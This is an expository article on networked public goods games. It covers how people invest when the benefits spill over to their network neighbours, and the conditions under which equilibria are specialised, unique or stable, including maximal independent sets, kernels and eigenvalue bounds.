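# Networked public goods games: private investment with benefits for neighbours

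## The model: private costs and benefits shared with neighbours

A networked public goods game is a model from economics and computer science in which each person decides whether, or how much, to invest in something that benefits both them and the people they are linked to. Each person bears the full cost of their own investment.

In *Inducing Equilibria in Networked Public Goods Games through Network Structure Modification*, Kempe, Yu and Vorobeychik (2020) give examples of networked public goods, including vaccination, security, crime reporting and a tool that neighbours can share. Someone who gets vaccinated is less likely to infect the people they meet. A firm that secures its computers closes a route that an attacker could use to reach its partners. A resident who reports a crime helps keep the street safe for others, and a household that buys a ladder can lend it next door.

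The model varies the ordinary public goods game, a standard exercise in experimental economics. Suppose four players hold ten tokens each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among them. Each token given returns half a token to every player, so the giver loses half a token and the group gains one. A player who cares only about their own earnings gives nothing. If all four do this, each ends with ten tokens instead of the twenty they would have if everyone gave everything. Who gives makes no difference in this game, because every token benefits all players equally.

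When benefits travel only along links, it matters who invests, because the same investment may help two people or two hundred. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, opened this line of research and found that on every social network self-interest can lead some people to contribute while others free ride, meaning they benefit without contributing. Allouch and King (2019), in *Constrained public goods in networks*, contrast such local goods with pure public goods, which benefit everyone. A pure public good is the special case in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

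A network consists of people (nodes) and links between pairs of them. Two linked people are neighbours, and a person's degree is their number of neighbours. Take Ann, Ben and Cleo, who live in a row. Ben has degree 2, Ann and Cleo have degree 1. The adjacency matrix G records the same information as a table, with a 1 where two people have a link and a 0 elsewhere:

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
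| Ann | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The entry in row i and column j is g_ij.

### Choosing how much to invest

Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, give person i a payoff of this form:

U_i = b_i(x_i + δ Σ_j g_ij x_j) − c_i x_i

Here x_i is i's investment, which can be zero or more. The sum covers only i's neighbours, since g_ij is 0 for everyone else. The spillover strength δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a neighbour's unit is worth to i relative to one of i's own. At δ = 1 they are worth the same, and at δ = 1/4 four of a neighbour's units replace one of i's. The benefit function b_i converts the combined amount into a value for i, and c_i is i's cost per unit invested.

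Bramoullé and colleagues assume that b_i keeps rising but ever more slowly (it is concave), that the first unit is worth more than it costs, and that units far enough along are not. A person with no neighbours would therefore invest up to the point where a little more is worth exactly what it costs. This is the stand-alone amount. A person with neighbours wants to reach the same combined amount and does not care where it comes from, so they count what arrives from the neighbours and make up the difference. If everyone has the same stand-alone amount, it can serve as the unit of measurement, and i's best reply (the investment that is best for i given what the others invest) becomes

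x_i = max(0, 1 − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j)

The zero is there because nobody can invest a negative amount, so someone whose neighbours supply more than enough invests nothing. Misiak and Dziubiński (2026), in *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks*, use the same formula. In one of their examples, a flat in a block benefits when the flats around it are warm, so its occupant can turn the radiator down.

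An equilibrium here means a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, which is a profile of definite choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Let δ be 1/4 for the three people in the row. In equilibrium, Ann and Cleo each invest 6/7 and Ben invests 4/7. Ben receives the equivalent of 3/7 from his two neighbours and adds the missing 4/7. Ann and Cleo each receive the equivalent of 1/7 from Ben and add 6/7. Although Ann and Cleo are not linked, each one's investment affects the other, because if Cleo invested more, Ben would cut back and Ann would have to invest more to make up for it.

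### Choosing yes or no

Many decisions do not come in amounts. Parents vaccinate a child or they do not. For such cases Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Equilibria in Binary Networked Public Goods Games*, let x_i be either 1 (invest) or 0, and write n_i for the number of i's neighbours who invest:

U_i = b_i(x_i + n_i) − c_i x_i

A neighbour's investment counts here for as much as one's own, and c_i is now the cost of investing at all. The only general requirement on b_i is that it never falls as more people invest. A person who invests gets b_i(n_i + 1) − c_i, and a person who does not gets b_i(n_i). Investing is at least as good as abstaining when

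b_i(n_i + 1) − b_i(n_i) ≥ c_i

So the decision depends on how much i's own investment would increase the benefit function, not on how much benefit i already has. Someone with no protection at all may not invest if a lone investment achieves little, while an investment may still be worthwhile for someone whose neighbours already do a great deal.

Kempe and colleagues define the investment degree set D_i as the set of all values of n_i at which i wants to invest. The table shows D_i for a person with four neighbours and a cost of 2.5, under four benefit functions.

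| Shape of b_i | Benefit with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 investors | Extra benefit from investing when 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 neighbours invest | D_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concave | 0, 5, 9, 12, 14, 15 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | {0, 1, 2} |
| Convex | 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | {2, 3, 4} |
| S-shaped | 0, 1, 5, 10, 14, 15 | 1, 4, 5, 4, 1 | {1, 2, 3} |
| One investor is enough | 0, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 15, 0, 0, 0, 0 | {0} |

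The pattern is general, and Kempe and colleagues prove it in a few lines. With a concave benefit function the steps never grow. If the step at two investing neighbours covers the cost, then so do the steps at one and at zero, and D_i runs from 0 up to some cut-off: the person invests if few others do. With a convex function the steps never shrink, so D_i runs from a cut-off to the top, and the person invests if many others do. An S-shaped function is convex at first and concave later. Its steps grow and then shrink, which makes D_i an unbroken run of numbers somewhere in the range. (In all of these cases D_i can also be empty, if investing never pays.)

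The lemma has a converse. For any set of numbers, if the benefit rises by 2 at each number in the set and by 0 elsewhere, and the cost is 1, the person will want to invest at exactly those numbers. Unless the shape of the benefit function is restricted, the model therefore allows a person who invests when zero or three neighbours do but not when one or two do. Because of the lemma, anyone looking for equilibria can ignore the benefits and costs and keep only the sets D_i.

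When the step exactly equals the cost, the person is indifferent. Kempe and colleagues assume that an indifferent person invests. Yu and colleagues had a tie rule in an earlier version of their paper but now allow either choice, so their equilibria can include people who abstain even though n_i lies in D_i.

The right shape depends on the good. One friend with a ladder is enough for someone who needs to borrow one, whereas lowering the crime rate may require many people to report crimes. Yu and colleagues point to S-shaped benefits in models of peer-to-peer computer networks and convex ones in models of social unrest.

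Economists call investments strategic substitutes when a neighbour's investment weakens one's own incentive to invest, and strategic complements when it strengthens that incentive. In *Network Games*, Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues (2006) link this distinction to the curvature of the benefit function. When the benefit depends on the sum of investments, a concave function makes them substitutes and a convex function makes them complements. An S-shaped function makes them complements while few neighbours invest and substitutes once many do. The continuous payoff given earlier is concave, so investments in that model are always substitutes.

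Suppose five people are all linked to one another, with the costs and benefits in the table. If benefits are concave, exactly three people invest in equilibrium. Each investor has two neighbours who invest, a number in D_i, and each abstainer has three, which is not in D_i. If benefits are convex, there are two equilibria, one in which nobody invests and one in which everybody does.

The last row of the table is an example of the best-shot game, the most extreme case of substitutes. A player gets the full benefit if they or any neighbour invests, and further investors add nothing. The benefit is usually set to 1 and the cost c between 0 and 1, so everyone would rather invest than go without, but would prefer that a neighbour invested instead. Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a shared video-streaming account in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints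 on Sharing*. Galeotti and colleagues illustrate the game on a star, a network in which one person in the centre is linked to everyone else and the others are not linked to each other. The game has two equilibria on this network, one in which only the centre invests and one in which everyone except the centre invests.

### Why self-interest misses the best outcome

Welfare is the sum of everyone's benefits minus everyone's costs. Under-provision means total investment is lower than in the profile that maximises welfare, and over-provision means it is higher.

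In the continuous game, if person i invests slightly more, welfare changes at the rate

(b_i′ − c_i) + δ Σ_j g_ij b_j′

where b_i′ is the value to i of a little more investment at current levels. A self-interested investor looks only at the bracket and stops when it reaches zero. The remaining term, the gain to the neighbours, is still positive at that point. Nobody pays i for it, so i leaves it out of the calculation.

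The row of three shows what follows. Give each person the benefit function b(z) = 2√z, where z is the combined amount, and a cost of 1 per unit, which makes the stand-alone amount 1 as before. The equilibrium and the profile with the highest welfare are then as follows:

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 2.29 |
| Highest welfare | 0.68 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 4.08 |

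Investment in equilibrium is too low and also badly distributed. Welfare is highest when Ben invests the most, because his investment helps two people. In equilibrium he invests the least, because he benefits from the investments of two neighbours. Moving to the better profile would raise welfare by about 10 per cent but cut Ben's own payoff from 1.43 to 0.78, so he does not choose to invest more.

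The yes-or-no game has the same gap. In the example with concave benefits, three of the five people invest. A fourth would gain only 2 from investing, at a cost of 2.5, so nobody else invests, although the other four people would gain 2 each. Welfare is highest when all five invest. With convex benefits, all five may end up not investing even though each would prefer to invest if two others did, so free riding is not the cause.

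Equilibria can have too much investment as well as too little. Kempe and colleagues write that equilibria involve significant under-investment in "practically all public goods scenarios", which fits the examples so far but is not a theorem. In the best-shot game on a star with five outer people, if only the centre invests, all six get the full benefit for a single cost c, and welfare is 6 − c. If the five outer people invest instead, welfare is 6 − 5c. Both outcomes are equilibria, but the second is a case of over-provision because five people invest when the centre's investment alone would have been enough.

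Best replies alone cannot settle which way the error goes. Bramoullé and colleagues point out that a game in which neighbours *harm* each other can have exactly the same best replies, for example with the payoff

U_i = x_i − x_i²/2 − δ Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j

Ann, Ben and Cleo would again choose 6/7, 4/7 and 6/7, but each would now be doing too much, because each ignores a harm instead of a benefit. We can find an equilibrium just by knowing how people respond to one another, but we need to know what they gain and lose to judge it.

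### What the model takes for granted

*Games Played on Networks* (Bramoullé and Kranton, 2015) sets out the standard version, in which the network is fixed and players know the whole game and choose simultaneously.

Full knowledge of the network is a strong assumption. Galeotti and colleagues study people who know only their own degree. For example, someone deciding whether to get a flu vaccine can guess how many people they will meet in the coming year, but not which ones. In the best-shot game, people who expect few contacts invest and those who expect many do not, because at least one of their many contacts has probably invested. On the star, this removes the equilibrium in which the centre invests.

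Everyone chooses at the same time, so nobody can wait to see what their neighbours do. In an equilibrium, each person's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, but the basic model does not explain how people reach one. Misiak and Dziubiński model this process by letting one randomly chosen person at a time switch to their best reply.

The links are fixed, so nobody can drop a friend who free rides. Links also run both ways, and an investor's benefit reaches every neighbour. Deligkas and colleagues allow links to run one way and benefits to reach only some neighbours. For example, a driver may pass a colleague's house on the way to work without the colleague passing the driver's, and a car has a limited number of seats. The best-shot game may then have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose Ann can share only with Ben, Ben only with Cleo, and Cleo only with Ann. If Ann buys, Ben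 need not, so Cleo must, and then Ann need not have bought.

Players are also selfish, so the payoff U_i contains only i's own benefit and cost. This selfishness causes much of the trouble in the row of three. If Ann, Ben and Cleo each gave the others' benefits and costs the same weight as their own, the profile with the highest welfare would be an equilibrium.

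## Who invests when a neighbour's investment fully replaces one's own

When a neighbour's unit is worth a quarter of one's own, Ann, Ben and Cleo all invest something. When it is worth as much as one's own (δ = 1), their row of three has only two equilibria. Either Ben invests 1 and the other two invest nothing, or Ann and Cleo invest 1 each and Ben invests nothing.

Bramoullé and Kranton analysed this case in their 2007 paper. Everyone wants the same total within reach, counting their own investment and their neighbours': the stand-alone amount, often written x* and again set to 1. With δ = 1 the best reply becomes

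x_i = max(0, 1 − Σ_j g_ij x_j)

A profile is an equilibrium if it passes two checks:

- everyone who invests has exactly 1 within reach;
- everyone who invests nothing has at least 1 within reach.

Ben cannot settle on an amount in between. If he invested 0.4, Ann and Cleo would add 0.6 each, so Ben would have 1.6 within reach and would stop investing. The same happens on any star with two or more outer people.

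*Refinement of the Equilibrium of Public Goods Games over Networks* (Pandit and Kulkarni, 2016) sets out the usual terms for the types of equilibrium. In a specialised equilibrium, each person invests either the full amount they would invest alone or nothing. In a distributed equilibrium, everyone invests something. Any other equilibrium is called hybrid. Bramoullé and Kranton concentrated on specialised equilibria, partly because only specialised equilibria can survive small disturbances to people's choices. Many networks, including the star, have no other kind.

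### Why investors form a maximal independent set

An independent set is a group of people with no links among them. It is maximal if adding anyone else would create a link within the group. A maximal independent set need not be the largest one. On a star, the centre alone is a maximal independent set, and so is the group of all the outer people.

Bramoullé and Kranton proved that a set of players can be the investors in a specialised equilibrium exactly when it is a maximal independent set. The proof only requires checking that no investor has a neighbour who invests and that every non-investor has at least one.

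In a specialised equilibrium, no two investors are linked, because each would then have at least 2 within reach and would do better to stop investing. Anyone who invests nothing must have at least one investor as a neighbour, because otherwise they would have nothing within reach. The group of investors is therefore maximal, meaning that adding anyone else would create a link within it.

If each member of a maximal independent set invests 1 and everyone else invests nothing, nobody gains by changing their investment. A member has no neighbours in the set, so they receive nothing from others and want to invest exactly 1. An outsider has at least one neighbour in the set, since otherwise they could be added to it, so they already receive at least 1 and want to invest nothing.

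Every network has such a set. We can build one by going through the people once, in any order, and adding each person who has no link to anybody already in the set. No two people in the finished set are linked, and everyone left out has a neighbour in it. So every network has at least one specialised equilibrium, however irregular its links.

The same argument covers the best-shot game, as Bramoullé and Kranton point out in their 2015 survey.

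### Three networks of four people

The table lists all the equilibria for four people in a row, in a circle, and in a complete network, where everyone is linked to everyone else.

| Network | Investors in the specialised equilibria | Other equilibria | Total investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row A-B-C-D | AC, AD or BD | A and B split 1 while D invests 1; or C and D split 1 while A invests 1 | 2 |
| Circle A-B-C-D-A | AC or BD | Everyone invests 1/3 | 2 or 4/3 |
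| Complete network | Any one person | Any other split of 1 | 1 |

In the row, B alone does not qualify, because D has no link to B and could join. The row also has hybrid equilibria between the three specialised ones. If B and D are investing, A can gradually take over from B. When A invests 0.3 and B invests 0.7, each has a total of exactly 1 from their own and their neighbours' investments, and C still has more than enough because D invests 1. Once only A and D invest, D can hand over to C in the same way. The equilibria of the row form one unbroken chain from BD through AD to AC.

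Such chains are common. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, show that a network has one if it has two maximal independent sets of the same size that differ in only one member. The two people who differ, u and v, must be neighbours, since otherwise v could have joined the set that contains u. It is an equilibrium for u and v to split 1 between them in any proportion while the members common to both sets invest 1 each. Everyone else is linked either to one of those common members or to both u and v, and so has neighbours who invest at least 1 in total. Bervoets and Faure checked every connected network of four to ten people. The condition holds for 4 of the 6 networks of four people and for 99.5 per cent of the 11.7 million networks of ten. These figures are lower bounds on the share of networks with a continuous range of equilibria, because some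 networks, such as a circle of six, have one without meeting the condition.

The circle of four has no such range. When A and C each invest 1, B and D each get 2 from their neighbours, so neither would invest to replace any part of A's contribution. In the only other equilibrium, everyone invests 1/3 and gets another 2/3 from their two neighbours.

In the complete network, everyone benefits from everything that anyone invests, so this is the pure public good again. Any division of a total investment of 1 among the four people passes both checks. The model therefore determines how much they invest in total but not how they divide it.

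Pandit and Kulkarni compared total investment across equilibria. Every network has a specialised equilibrium whose total is at least as high as in any other equilibrium. The lowest total may belong to a distributed equilibrium, as in the circle, where it is 4/3 instead of 2. In networks without any circles, some specialised equilibrium also has the lowest total. The row of four belongs to a narrower class in which all equilibria have the same total. (A higher total does not by itself mean higher welfare.)

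### Who gets to free ride

In the circle, A, B, C and D are identical people in identical positions, yet in a specialised equilibrium two of them make all the investments. With the benefit function b(z) = 2√z and a cost of 1 per unit, an investor gets a payoff of 1 and a free rider gets 2.83. If everyone invested 1/3, each would get 1.67. No difference between A and B explains why A invests and B doesn't, and the profile with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium.

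In any network, not just the circle, everyone with at least one neighbour invests in some specialised equilibrium and free rides in another, wherever they are in the network. The search for a maximal independent set can start with anyone, and the person it starts with invests. If it starts with one of their neighbours instead, the same person free rides.

The number of possible outcomes rises quickly with the number of people. A row of four has three specialised equilibria, a row of ten has 16 and a row of twenty has 265. Bramoullé and Kranton note in their 2015 survey that the growth can be exponential.

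In the ordinary public goods game, selfish players all give nothing, but here the first unit is worth more than it costs. Every neighbourhood therefore has at least one investor in equilibrium, and a person can free ride only if a neighbour invests. The equilibrium conditions do not determine who invests. That depends on something outside the model, such as habit, a convention, or who happened to act first.

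Differences between people can also determine who invests. Suppose Ann and Ben are each other's only neighbours, and Ann wants a total of 1 but Ben wants 2. If Ann invested anything, Ben would still top up the total to 2, which is more than Ann wants, so she would stop. In the only equilibrium, Ben invests 2 and Ann invests nothing. The freedom to swap roles depends on everyone wanting the same amount.

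### One-way links

Benefits often flow in only one direction. When an upstream town cleans up its waste water, towns downstream benefit, but their own clean-up does nothing for the upstream town. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks*, extended the characterisation to such cases.

When links can run one way, kernels replace maximal independent sets. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the concept of a kernel in 1944. A kernel is a group of people such that no member benefits from another member's investment and everyone outside the group benefits from at least one member's. If all links run both ways, kernels and maximal independent sets are the same. Huang and colleagues prove that a profile in which people invest either 1 or nothing is an equilibrium exactly when its investors form a kernel. The proof is the same as before, except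 that the link between an outsider and an investor must now carry the benefit from the investor to the outsider.

A network with one-way links need not have a kernel. The best-shot game had no equilibrium when Ann could share only with Ben, Ben only with Cleo and Cleo only with Ann, and for the same reason there is no specialised equilibrium here. But people can now choose how much to invest, and if each invests 1/2, each receives another 1/2 from one other person and has 1 in total. Huang and colleagues note that this is the only equilibrium. If Ben's investment also helps Ann, there is a specialised equilibrium in which Ben invests 1 and the other two invest nothing.

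A specialised equilibrium may not exist when one-way links form a circle with an odd number of people. Investors and free riders have to alternate around the circle, which works with four people but not with three. Huang and colleagues use a 1946 theorem by Moses Richardson, which implies that a specialised equilibrium exists in every network without odd circles of one-way benefits. A network with odd circles can still have one if other links supply the missing benefit, but nobody has found a practical test that settles every case.

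If the network has no circles, there is exactly one specialised equilibrium, and we can find it step by step. Suppose four towns, A, B, C and D, lie along a river in that order from the source down, and each town's clean-up benefits only the next one. A receives nothing, so it must invest. B then has enough and invests nothing. C therefore gets no help and must invest, so D does not. If the links were two-way, the same row of towns would have three specialised equilibria, but with one-way links the only one left is the one in which A and C invest.

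If the benefits start to flow both ways, AC remains an equilibrium, and AD and BD become equilibria too. Huang and colleagues prove that making one-way links mutual never destroys a specialised equilibrium, though it may add others. The investors had no links among themselves in either direction, so they still receive nothing, and free riders receive at least as much as before. Equilibria with in-between amounts can be destroyed. For example, if Ann, Ben and Cleo each invest 1/2 and all the links among them become mutual, each receives a total of 1 from the other two and would rather invest nothing.

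Huang and colleagues also cite a theorem about large random networks. If each possible one-way link exists with the same fixed probability, independently of the others, the chance that a specialised equilibrium exists approaches 1 as the number of people grows. This offers only limited reassurance about real social networks, because the average number of links per person in such a random network grows in proportion to the population, while people in larger cities do not have proportionally more friends.

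### Limits on what one person can do

So far a single investor could always supply the whole stand-alone amount. Someone with little money or time may not be able to. Allouch and King therefore let each person invest at most 1 while wanting a total of k within reach, where k is at least 1. The best reply is to fill the gap as far as the limit allows:

x_i = max(0, min(1, k − Σ_j g_ij x_j))

At k = 1 this is the original game. For larger k, Allouch and King look for equilibria in which everyone invests either 1 or nothing. If k is a whole number, the conditions are that each investor has at most k − 1 investing neighbours and each free rider has at least k. Unlike in the original game, investors can be linked to one another. Every network contains a group of investors that meets these conditions, so there is always an all-or-nothing equilibrium.

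If k is not a whole number, an equilibrium may require someone to invest only part of the maximum. Take a complete network of four people who can each invest at most 1 and who each want a total of k = 1.5. If one person invests 1, the others still want more, and if two people invest 1 each, the total of 2 is more than either of them wants. In one equilibrium, one person invests 1, another invests 0.5, and the other two invest nothing.

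On a star, the limit can also determine who free rides. Take a centre and three outer people. If k = 1, either the centre or the outer people may invest. If k is 2 or 3, each outer person has only the centre as a neighbour and would be at least 1 short even if the centre invested fully, so all three invest 1. The centre then has 3 within reach and invests nothing. People with few neighbours cannot rely on them when each neighbour can invest only a little, so the free rider here is the person with the most links. At k = 4 the centre has to invest as well.

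*Public goods in networks with constraints on sharing* (2019) instead limits sharing. People can invest enough, but they can pass the benefit to only a limited number of neighbours, whom they choose. Specialised equilibria still exist, but the investors in one equilibrium may be a proper subset of the investors in another. This cannot happen with maximal independent sets, because the smaller set would not be maximal. The paper also finds that, for some of these equilibria, another outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

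### Knowing only one's own degree

The equilibrium people end up in matters a great deal to them, but to choose a role in one, a person has to know something about what particular neighbours will do. In Galeotti and colleagues' version of the best-shot game, people lack that knowledge. They know only their own degree and how degrees are distributed in the population.

Suppose each neighbour invests with probability q, independently of the others. Someone with k neighbours then has no investing neighbour with probability (1 − q)^k. Investing gives a certain payoff of 1 − c, and abstaining gives 1 unless nobody else invests, so investing is worthwhile if

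(1 − q)^k ≥ c

The left side shrinks as k grows, so people with a degree above some cut-off do not invest. Galeotti and colleagues show that there is only one equilibrium in which people with the same degree behave alike.

In one example, c = 25/64, or about 0.39, and a neighbour is equally likely to have degree 1 or 2. Only people with degree 1 invest. For people with degree 2, the chance that neither neighbour invests is 1/4, which is less than c. These better-connected people also expect a higher payoff, 0.75 compared with 0.61 for the investors.

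Now suppose everyone has one more neighbour, so that a neighbour has degree 2 or 3 with equal probability. If everyone with degree 2 invested, each of them would prefer to rely on the others, and if none did, each would prefer to invest. In equilibrium they choose at random, investing with probability 3/4, while people with degree 3 never invest. People with degree 2 are therefore more likely to invest than before, but the chance that a given neighbour invests falls from 1/2 to 3/8, because neighbours now have more links of their own to rely on.

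Ignorance removes most of the multiple equilibria, but it can leave people with no investment within reach. If the people in a circle of four play by this rule at the same cost, all have degree 2 and each invests with probability 3/8. Nobody is designated to invest, so about a quarter of the time a given person has neither their own investment nor a neighbour's. That never happens in an equilibrium where people know what their neighbours do.

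Which assumption fits depends on when people decide. People choose whether to get a flu vaccine before they know whom they will meet that winter, but neighbours on a street can watch one another and adjust. Bramoullé and Kranton note in their survey that people can adjust this way by seeing only what their own neighbours do, not the whole network. In an intermediate case, people know their neighbours' degrees as well as their own. Galeotti and colleagues find that the pattern can then fail, and people with more links may invest where people with fewer do not.

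## Partial spillovers: when the equilibrium is unique and when it is stable

The game between Ann, Ben and Cleo has one equilibrium when δ = 1/4 and two when δ = 1. To find the δ at which a network goes from one equilibrium to several, we let δ take any value between 0 and 1 in the best reply max(0, 1 − δ Σ_j g_ij x_j).

### Conditions for investors and non-investors

Bramoullé and colleagues divide people into active players, who invest something, and inactive players, who invest nothing. Let A be the set of active players and x_A the list of their investments. G_A is the part of the adjacency matrix for links among active players, and G_N−A,A is the part for links between inactive and active players. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when

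(I + δG_A) x_A = **1**

δG_N−A,A x_A ≥ **1**

Here I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and **1** is a column of ones. Each row of the first condition applies to one investor, and each row of the second applies to one non-investor. These are the same two checks as in the case δ = 1, except that neighbours' investments are now multiplied by δ.

We can find the equilibria by guessing who invests, solving the first set of equations, and checking that no investment is negative and that everyone else receives enough. Doing this for every possible group finds all the equilibria, except at a few values of δ where the equations for some group do not have exactly one solution. This is slow, since twenty people form more than a million groups. No method that lists every equilibrium can be fast on all networks, because the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with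 the number of people.

For four people in a row, there is a single equilibrium in which everyone invests as long as δ is below about 0.618. Above that there are three. At δ = 0.8 they are:

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone invests | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 2.07 |
| B invests nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.11 |
| C invests nothing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 | 1 | 2.11 |

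None of these is specialised. If only A and C invested, D would receive 0.8 from C and would want to invest too. Maximal independent sets give an equilibrium on every network at δ = 1, but not necessarily when a neighbour's unit is worth even slightly less than one's own.

### The lowest eigenvalue

The number 0.618 comes from the eigenvalues of G. Give each person in a network a number, then replace it with the sum of their neighbours' numbers. This is what multiplying by G does. For certain lists of numbers, the new list is just the old one multiplied by a constant. The constant is an eigenvalue of G and the list is an eigenvector. A circle of four people has these:

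| Numbers for A, B, C, D | Sums of neighbours' numbers | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | −2, 2, −2, 2 | −2 |

The numbers can also be read as small changes in investment. In the last row, A and C invest a little more and B and D a little less. If each of A's neighbours cuts back by one unit, A wants to invest 2δ more. When δ is above 0.5, this exceeds A's original one-unit increase, so A and C keep raising their investment while B and D keep cutting theirs. In the first row, everyone invests a little more, which gives everyone a reason to cut back, so the change does not reinforce itself. When investments are substitutes, the most negative eigenvalue, λ_min, determines how strongly a change can reinforce itself.

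Bramoullé and colleagues proved that there is only one equilibrium whenever

δ < 1/|λ_min(G)|

For the row of four, λ_min is about −1.618, which gives the threshold of 0.618. For the circle, λ_min is −2, so the threshold is 0.5.

When δ is below 0.5, the only equilibrium is for everyone in the circle to invest 1/(1 + 2δ). At exactly 0.5 there is a continuous range of equilibria, in which A and C each invest any amount a between 0 and 1 while B and D each invest 1 − a. At δ = 0.6 there are three equilibria. In the first, everyone invests about 0.45, for a total of about 1.82. In the second, A and C invest 1 each, for a total of 2, and B and D invest nothing because each already receives 1.2 from A and C. The third is the same with the roles reversed.

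The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. Ann, Ben and Cleo's row has λ_min = −√2, so the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium only up to δ = 0.71, but there is only one for every δ below 1. Ben's investment falls as δ rises and reaches zero at δ = 0.5, after which Ann and Cleo invest 1 each. Every star behaves like this. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, as in the circle, the condition is also necessary, so there is always more than one equilibrium above the threshold.

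A version of the theorem covers one-way links by using the average of G and G with every link reversed. When Ann can benefit only Ben, Ben only Cleo and Cleo only Ann, the lowest eigenvalue of this average is −1/2. The equilibrium is therefore unique even at δ = 1, which agrees with Huang and colleagues, who find that all three must invest 1/2.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses a potential function, a single quantity that everyone acts as if they were trying to maximise. In this game it is

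φ(x) = Σ_i x_i − ½ Σ_i x_i² − δ Σ x_i x_j

where the last sum runs over linked pairs, counting each pair once. Hold everyone else's investment fixed, and the x_i that makes φ largest is i's best reply. In the game where neighbours harm each other, φ also changes by exactly as much as i's payoff whenever i changes their investment. The public goods game has the same best replies, so φ finds its equilibria too.

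φ is like the height of a landscape in which each person can move only by changing their own investment. At an equilibrium, nobody can climb by moving alone. If the landscape is a single dome, this is true only at the top, so there is only one equilibrium. The landscape is a dome (φ is strictly concave) when 1 + δλ is positive for every eigenvalue λ. The lowest eigenvalue sets the tightest limit, δ < 1/|λ_min|.

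The height of the landscape at an equilibrium is half the total investment there, so the equilibrium with the most investment is always the highest point. On the circle at δ = 0.6, the height is 0.91 when everyone invests equally and 1 when only two people invest. Raising δ lowers the landscape or leaves it unchanged, so it never increases the largest total investment an equilibrium can reach. On the circle, this maximum falls from 4 at δ = 0 to 2 at δ = 0.5, and stays at 2 for larger δ. Height does not measure welfare, because the games with helpful and harmful neighbours have the same landscape.

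### Two-sided networks

The lowest eigenvalue is large in magnitude when people fall into two groups with many links between the groups and few within them. Any change then bounces back and forth between the two sides. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six people, each with nine links and three neighbours per person. In the first, everyone in one group of three is linked to everyone in the other, with no links inside either group, and λ_min is −3. The second is two triangles with their matching corners linked, and λ_min is −2. If someone in a triangle invests more, two of the neighbours who cut back are linked to each other, so they share the adjustment. The equilibrium is unique up to δ = 1/3 in the first network and up to 1/2 in the second.

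For any division of n people into two groups,

|λ_min| ≥ (2/n) × (links between the groups − links within them)

For an even number of people n, the largest possible value of |λ_min| is n/2, which occurs when the network has two equal sides with every possible link between them and none within. With 100 people, the theorem then guarantees a single equilibrium only for δ below 0.02. In a complete network, λ_min is −1 however many people there are, so the equilibrium is unique for every δ below 1. The threshold therefore depends on where the links are, and more links do not always lower it.

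The arrangement of links affects which firms do research in an example with eight firms in two towns, where every firm learns from three others. If each firm has two partners in its own town and one in the other, λ_min is −3, and at δ = 0.4 four firms do all the research in any stable outcome. Replacing two of the four links between the towns with one link inside each town raises λ_min to about −2.24. At the same δ, all eight firms then do research, each investing 0.45.

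### Investment and position in the network

Solving the first equilibrium condition gives the investment of each active player. If δ is small enough, we can write the solution as a series:

x_i = 1 − δw₁ + δ²w₂ − δ³w₃ + …

Here w_k is the number of walks of k steps that start at i and follow links between investors, including walks that double back. The signs alternate because a neighbour's investment lets i invest less, while an investment by a neighbour's neighbour leads i to invest more, as Cleo's investment did for Ann. For Ben at δ = 1/4, the series begins 1 − 0.5 + 0.125 − 0.0625 and converges to 4/7, as before.

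Network researchers call this kind of weighted count Bonacich centrality. In 1987 the sociologist Phillip Bonacich, in *Power and Centrality*, proposed a family of such measures, after research had found that central positions do not always bring power in exchange networks. The weight on each further step can be negative. In a 2010 version of their paper, Bramoullé and colleagues show that

x_i = 1 − δc_i

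where c_i is i's Bonacich centrality among the investors, with weight −δ. With a negative weight, people tend to be more central if their neighbours have few other neighbours. Such neighbours have little help from elsewhere and invest a lot, so the person next to them can invest less.

Degree alone therefore does not predict who invests more. In a row of five people with δ = 1/4, the second and third both have two neighbours, but the second invests 0.62 and the third 0.69, because the second is next to someone at the end of the row, who invests 0.85. For any δ below 1, however, an investor who has all of another investor's neighbours and others as well invests less than that other investor.

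All of this applies only among people who invest. We need to know who the investors are before calculating anyone's centrality, and above the uniqueness threshold, the set of investors may differ from one equilibrium to another.

### When the response is not a straight line

So far each extra unit from a neighbour has reduced a person's own investment by the same amount, δ, until that investment reaches zero. Allouch (2015), in *On the private provision of public goods on networks*, drops this assumption. People divide their income between private spending and a public good, and a neighbour's unit is worth as much as their own. What they receive from neighbours works like extra income. Someone who gets one more unit may want 0.7 more of the public good in total and 0.3 more private spending, so they cut their own investment by 0.3.

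Write γ′ for the share of an extra unit of income that goes to the public good, 0.7 in this example. The reduction in one's own investment is 1 − γ′, which plays the part of δ. Allouch proves that there is exactly one equilibrium if everyone's γ′ satisfies

1 + 1/λ_min(G) < γ′ < 1

The share can differ between people and change with income, as long as it stays within these limits. On the circle of four, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In a complete network the lower limit is 0, and the result becomes the theorem that Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved in 1986 for pure public goods.

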